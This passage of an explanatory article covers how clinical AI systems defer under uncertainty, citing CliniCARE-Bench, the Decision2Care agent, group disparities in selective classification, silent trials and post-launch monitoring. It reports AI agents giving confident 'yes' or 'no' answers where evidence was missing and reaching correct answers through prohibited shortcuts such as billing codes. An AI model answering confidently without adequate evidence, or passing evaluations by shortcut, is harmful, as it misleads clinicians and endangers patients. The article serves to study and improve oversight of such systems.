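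Both tests are somewhat artificial. Exam questions nearly always have a right answer among the options, so a model's learned tendency to pick one is partly reasonable. The *JAMA* questions also ask what to do next, and a doctor might accept some of the "wrong" actions when the best one is missing. Guo and colleagues did not examine how close the wrong answers were to the right one.

### Agents searching real records

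In practice, a model may have to find the evidence before it can judge whether there is enough. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with records from the Boston hospital. Clinicians developed 25 questions like those that come up when a hospital reviews its own care, and the benchmark applies each to 30 patients, for a total of 750 cases. An AI agent searches the patient's record and the relevant guidelines, then answers "yes", "no", "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous".

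One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The main evidence is a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. If the only creatinine test in those 48 hours was normal, the right answer is "lack of data", because a later rise could have gone unmeasured. If the patient is on long-term dialysis, the right answer is "medically ambiguous", because the usual creatinine limits no longer apply.

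The distinction helps determine whom the model should defer to. For a patient still in the hospital, the first problem needs someone who can order a test, and the second needs a specialist's judgment.

In a shorter article about the results, also called *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) report that the best of 16 systems was right in 76.1% of cases and the worst in 65.3%. When a case called for one of the two indeterminate answers, the systems gave a definite "yes" or "no" between 21.3% and 55.3% of the time. Every system was less prone to the opposite mistake, abstaining when the record supported a definite answer, which happened between 7.3% and 16.5% of the time.

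In one case, the agents had to decide whether the record established what had made a patient with cirrhosis confused. They found that the patient had stopped taking a medicine that prevents such episodes. But the patient also had fluid in the abdomen, which nobody had tested for infection, the most dangerous possible trigger. The right answer was "lack of data". Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer anyway, and seven ruled out infection because blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray were negative.

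An agent can also reach the right answer by a method that would fail on another patient. The clinicians therefore listed prohibited shortcuts, such as relying on a billing code alone. When the researchers counted only right answers reached without a shortcut, scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points, with Gemini 3.1 Pro falling the most, from 72.7% to 57.9%. Running a system three times mostly reproduced its errors, and more reasoning effort raised accuracy by only 0.7 points.

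Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference answers, which three AI systems produced. All three agreed on 556 cases. On another 183, two agreed, and their answer became the reference. Clinicians checked a sample and agreed with all 46 of its unanimous answers but only 18 of its 24 majority answers. If the rest are similar, about 46 of the 750 reference answers are wrong, so a perfect system would score about 94%. Even allowing for this, many of the errors are real. The tested systems were general agents without local tuning, and newer models have since appeared, so a hospital should treat the results as a reason to test its own system, not as an estimate of how it will perform.

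### Replacing the decisive results

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, published in November 2026, is a better example of testing deferral by changing the evidence. Its agent, Decision2Care, chooses examinations and tests one at a time and gives a probability for every option instead of writing out its reasoning. The researchers ran it on 546 emergency admissions from the Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. It answered if its confidence in the final diagnosis was at least 0.70, a threshold the researchers had set so that it would answer about half the cases.

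They then ran it again without the patients' histories, and again with the decisive test results replaced by normal ones:

| Evidence | Accuracy on all cases | Cases kept | Accuracy on kept cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record (one run) | 87.0% | 49.3% | 98.5% |
| History withheld (five runs) | 59.4% | 35.1% | 97.5% |
| Decisive results replaced by normal ones (five runs) | 22.2% | 4.2% | 84.3% |

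With the decisive results replaced, the agent kept only 20 to 25 cases per run. Its accuracy on these fell sharply to 84.3%, but with about 23 cases that is only three or four errors, compared with four when it had the complete record. The agent was now wrong about more than 400 patients, but it deferred on nearly all of them. By contrast, the failing model in the earlier example hardly reduced its coverage as its errors multiplied.

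In each of the four errors the agent kept with the complete record, its confidence rose from below 0.5 to above 0.7 after a single imaging report. In one case, the patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones, but the agent diagnosed an inflamed gallbladder and never ordered the enzyme test for pancreatitis. When the researchers added the enzyme result, the diagnosis stayed the same but confidence fell to 0.62, low enough to defer. The agent's confidence may therefore respond well to missing or contradictory evidence but poorly to a report that supports a plausible wrong diagnosis.

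The agent's coverage also varied by disease. It kept 130 of the 148 patients with appendicitis and diagnosed all of them correctly. Of the other 398 patients, it kept only 139, or about 35%. At a hospital with a smaller share of appendicitis patients, it would defer more often than the overall figure suggests.

Decision2Care takes about two seconds per patient, and running all 546 cases cost $1.31, so a hospital can repeat an entire test set with each type of evidence deleted in turn. When the researchers did this, removing two pancreatic enzyme tests lowered accuracy by 54 points in the pancreatitis patients who had those tests. Removing routine blood tests, vital signs or examination findings changed overall accuracy by at most 1.3 points. A model should defer when it is missing evidence that affects accuracy as much as the enzyme tests did, and deletions that barely change accuracy make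 a good control.

However, the deferral tests all used one hospital's patients. The researchers used Stanford records to test the agent's predictions of death, but not to test whether it deferred the right diagnoses.

### Unequal errors between patient groups

Abstaining can improve average accuracy while making some patients worse off. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues showed this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained less than the others, and in some cases its accuracy fell.

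One task was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for tubes instead of fluid. It then does worst on patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients most need a diagnosis because they may still be untreated.

Suppose there are 100 such patients, and the model classifies 60 of them correctly. It makes most of its 40 errors with high confidence because it found no tube. A stricter threshold might remove 30 low-confidence correct answers but only 5 errors. The model would then be correct on 30 of the 65 patients it still classifies, or 46%. On the actual X-rays, accuracy for the worst group rose slightly at some thresholds and fell at others.

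Abstaining can raise a model's accuracy in every group and still widen the gap between groups. In a test with pairs of sentences, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between the two grew from 12 points to 20.

Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training with GroupDRO, which gives more weight to groups the model predicts poorly. When accuracy was similar across groups before abstention, abstaining improved accuracy in every group. But GroupDRO requires knowing the groups during training. A hospital can identify groups by pregnancy or age, but perhaps not a group that nobody has thought to record.

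A model may also defer more often for some groups than for others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that a model's uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, whose members then lose its help more often. Deferred pregnant patients may get better care than patients the model answers if an obstetrician sees them quickly, but they will get worse care if they wait in a long queue. A hospital should therefore compare coverage, selective error, system error and waiting time across groups.

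### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a model runs on current patients but staff don't see its output. Dutta and colleagues hid the sepsis scores from clinicians when they tested the model at Mass General Brigham. A test on old records can be misleading because a finished chart may contain results that arrived hours after the model would have needed them, whereas a silent trial gives the model only the information available at the time. The hospital can also see how many cases the model would have deferred on each shift, and why.

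A silent trial also keeps the alerts from changing the outcomes used to judge them, because nobody acts on the output. Once alerts are live, a correct warning may lead to early antibiotics that prevent sepsis, and the warning will then look like a false alarm.

Silent trials can't measure how the recipient responds, because nobody receives the case. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review from November 2026, recommends testing the whole pathway, including clinicians' responses and patients' outcomes. It also recommends gradual deployment and an advance plan for withdrawing the model. After a silent trial, a hospital could turn on deferral in one ward and have a second clinician check a sample of the cases.

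A silent trial also can't replace deliberate tests on rare groups. Even the large one at Mass General Brigham included only one septic obstetric patient.

### Monitoring after launch

Once a model is in use, its deferral rate is the easiest thing to monitor, because the hospital doesn't have to wait for outcomes. A sudden rise can indicate new kinds of patients or a broken laboratory feed. A fall needs checking too, since a software fault that turned off the input check would lower the rate and look like an improvement.

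But tracking the deferral rate isn't enough. In the earlier example, it rose by only five percentage points while errors multiplied, so the hospital also needs to check a random sample of the cases the model answered. Suppose it reviews 50 of these a month and investigates if four or more are wrong. If the true error rate is still 2%, it will investigate unnecessarily in about 2% of months. If the rate has risen to 15%, it will investigate in the first month about 95% of the time. A smaller increase is harder to detect. If the true error rate is 4%, the hospital will investigate in only about 14% of months, so it should also add up the results over longer periods.

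Reviewers must choose cases at random. If they check only those that staff complain about, they will miss errors that everyone accepted. They may also need to wait for outcomes, which can take a month for a readmission prediction.

Researchers have not agreed on when monitoring results should lead a hospital to act. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, described the evidence on particular monitoring methods as sparse and mixed. Two years later, *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* still listed open questions about which measures should trigger action and how to check calibration when outcomes are late or scarce.

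It is also often unclear who should do this work. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. The title overstates this finding, because a hospital may have had oversight that the study didn't mention. But deferral rules need this oversight more than most software does, since working clinicians are the first to learn that a protocol or a patient population has changed.

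*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) describes an "accountability vacuum", in which responsibility for monitoring and correcting a system is not clearly assigned or doesn't work in practice. A hospital can avoid part of this problem by giving one named person the authority to raise the threshold or turn the model off.

### What regulators and doctors expect

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration increasingly emphasizes transparency, monitoring after launch and controlled changes to AI devices. It adds that having a human in the loop is not enough if that person can't reliably detect errors or has too little time to check for them. Yesil writes that regulators, including Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration, increasingly require continuous tracking of performance in real use.

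An FDA-cleared AI device may still have little evidence behind it. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for studies of every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search could have missed some unregistered studies, but not enough to change the results much.

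*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* warns buyers not to treat market authorization as proof that a device is safe in their own setting. The warning matters even more for a locally specialized model, because retraining by the hospital changes the model that the vendor tested elsewhere.

Standard checklists can make a study easier to assess. *Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and treatment of thyroid cancer* lists TRIPOD+AI for prediction models, DECIDE-AI for early clinical evaluation and CONSORT-AI for trials, but notes that following them doesn't show that a study is sound or that a system works. It also recommends that hospitals write down how staff should escalate uncertain outputs and resolve disagreements with the model.

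In May 2026, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published "Can AI Say 'I Don't Know'?" by Andrea Sikora, Leo Celi and Raja-Elie Abdulnour. In its summary of the article for patients, CancerConnect suggests that health systems could track how often an AI system expresses uncertainty and compare this with its accuracy and with patients' outcomes. It adds that AI tools should perhaps call in a clinician more readily for serious decisions, such as the choice of cancer treatment.

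In *Can AI Say “I Don’t Know” in Clinical Medicine?*, Monnerat discusses the same article and proposes testing whether a model detects missing data, conflicting evidence, questions outside its scope and its own low confidence. The hospital should decide who reviews the cases the model flags, and how fast. Monnerat also asks whether appropriate behavior under uncertainty should be a required part of validating clinical AI. A regulator that required it would have to set standards for errors and coverage, both on ordinary cases and on those outside the model's scope.
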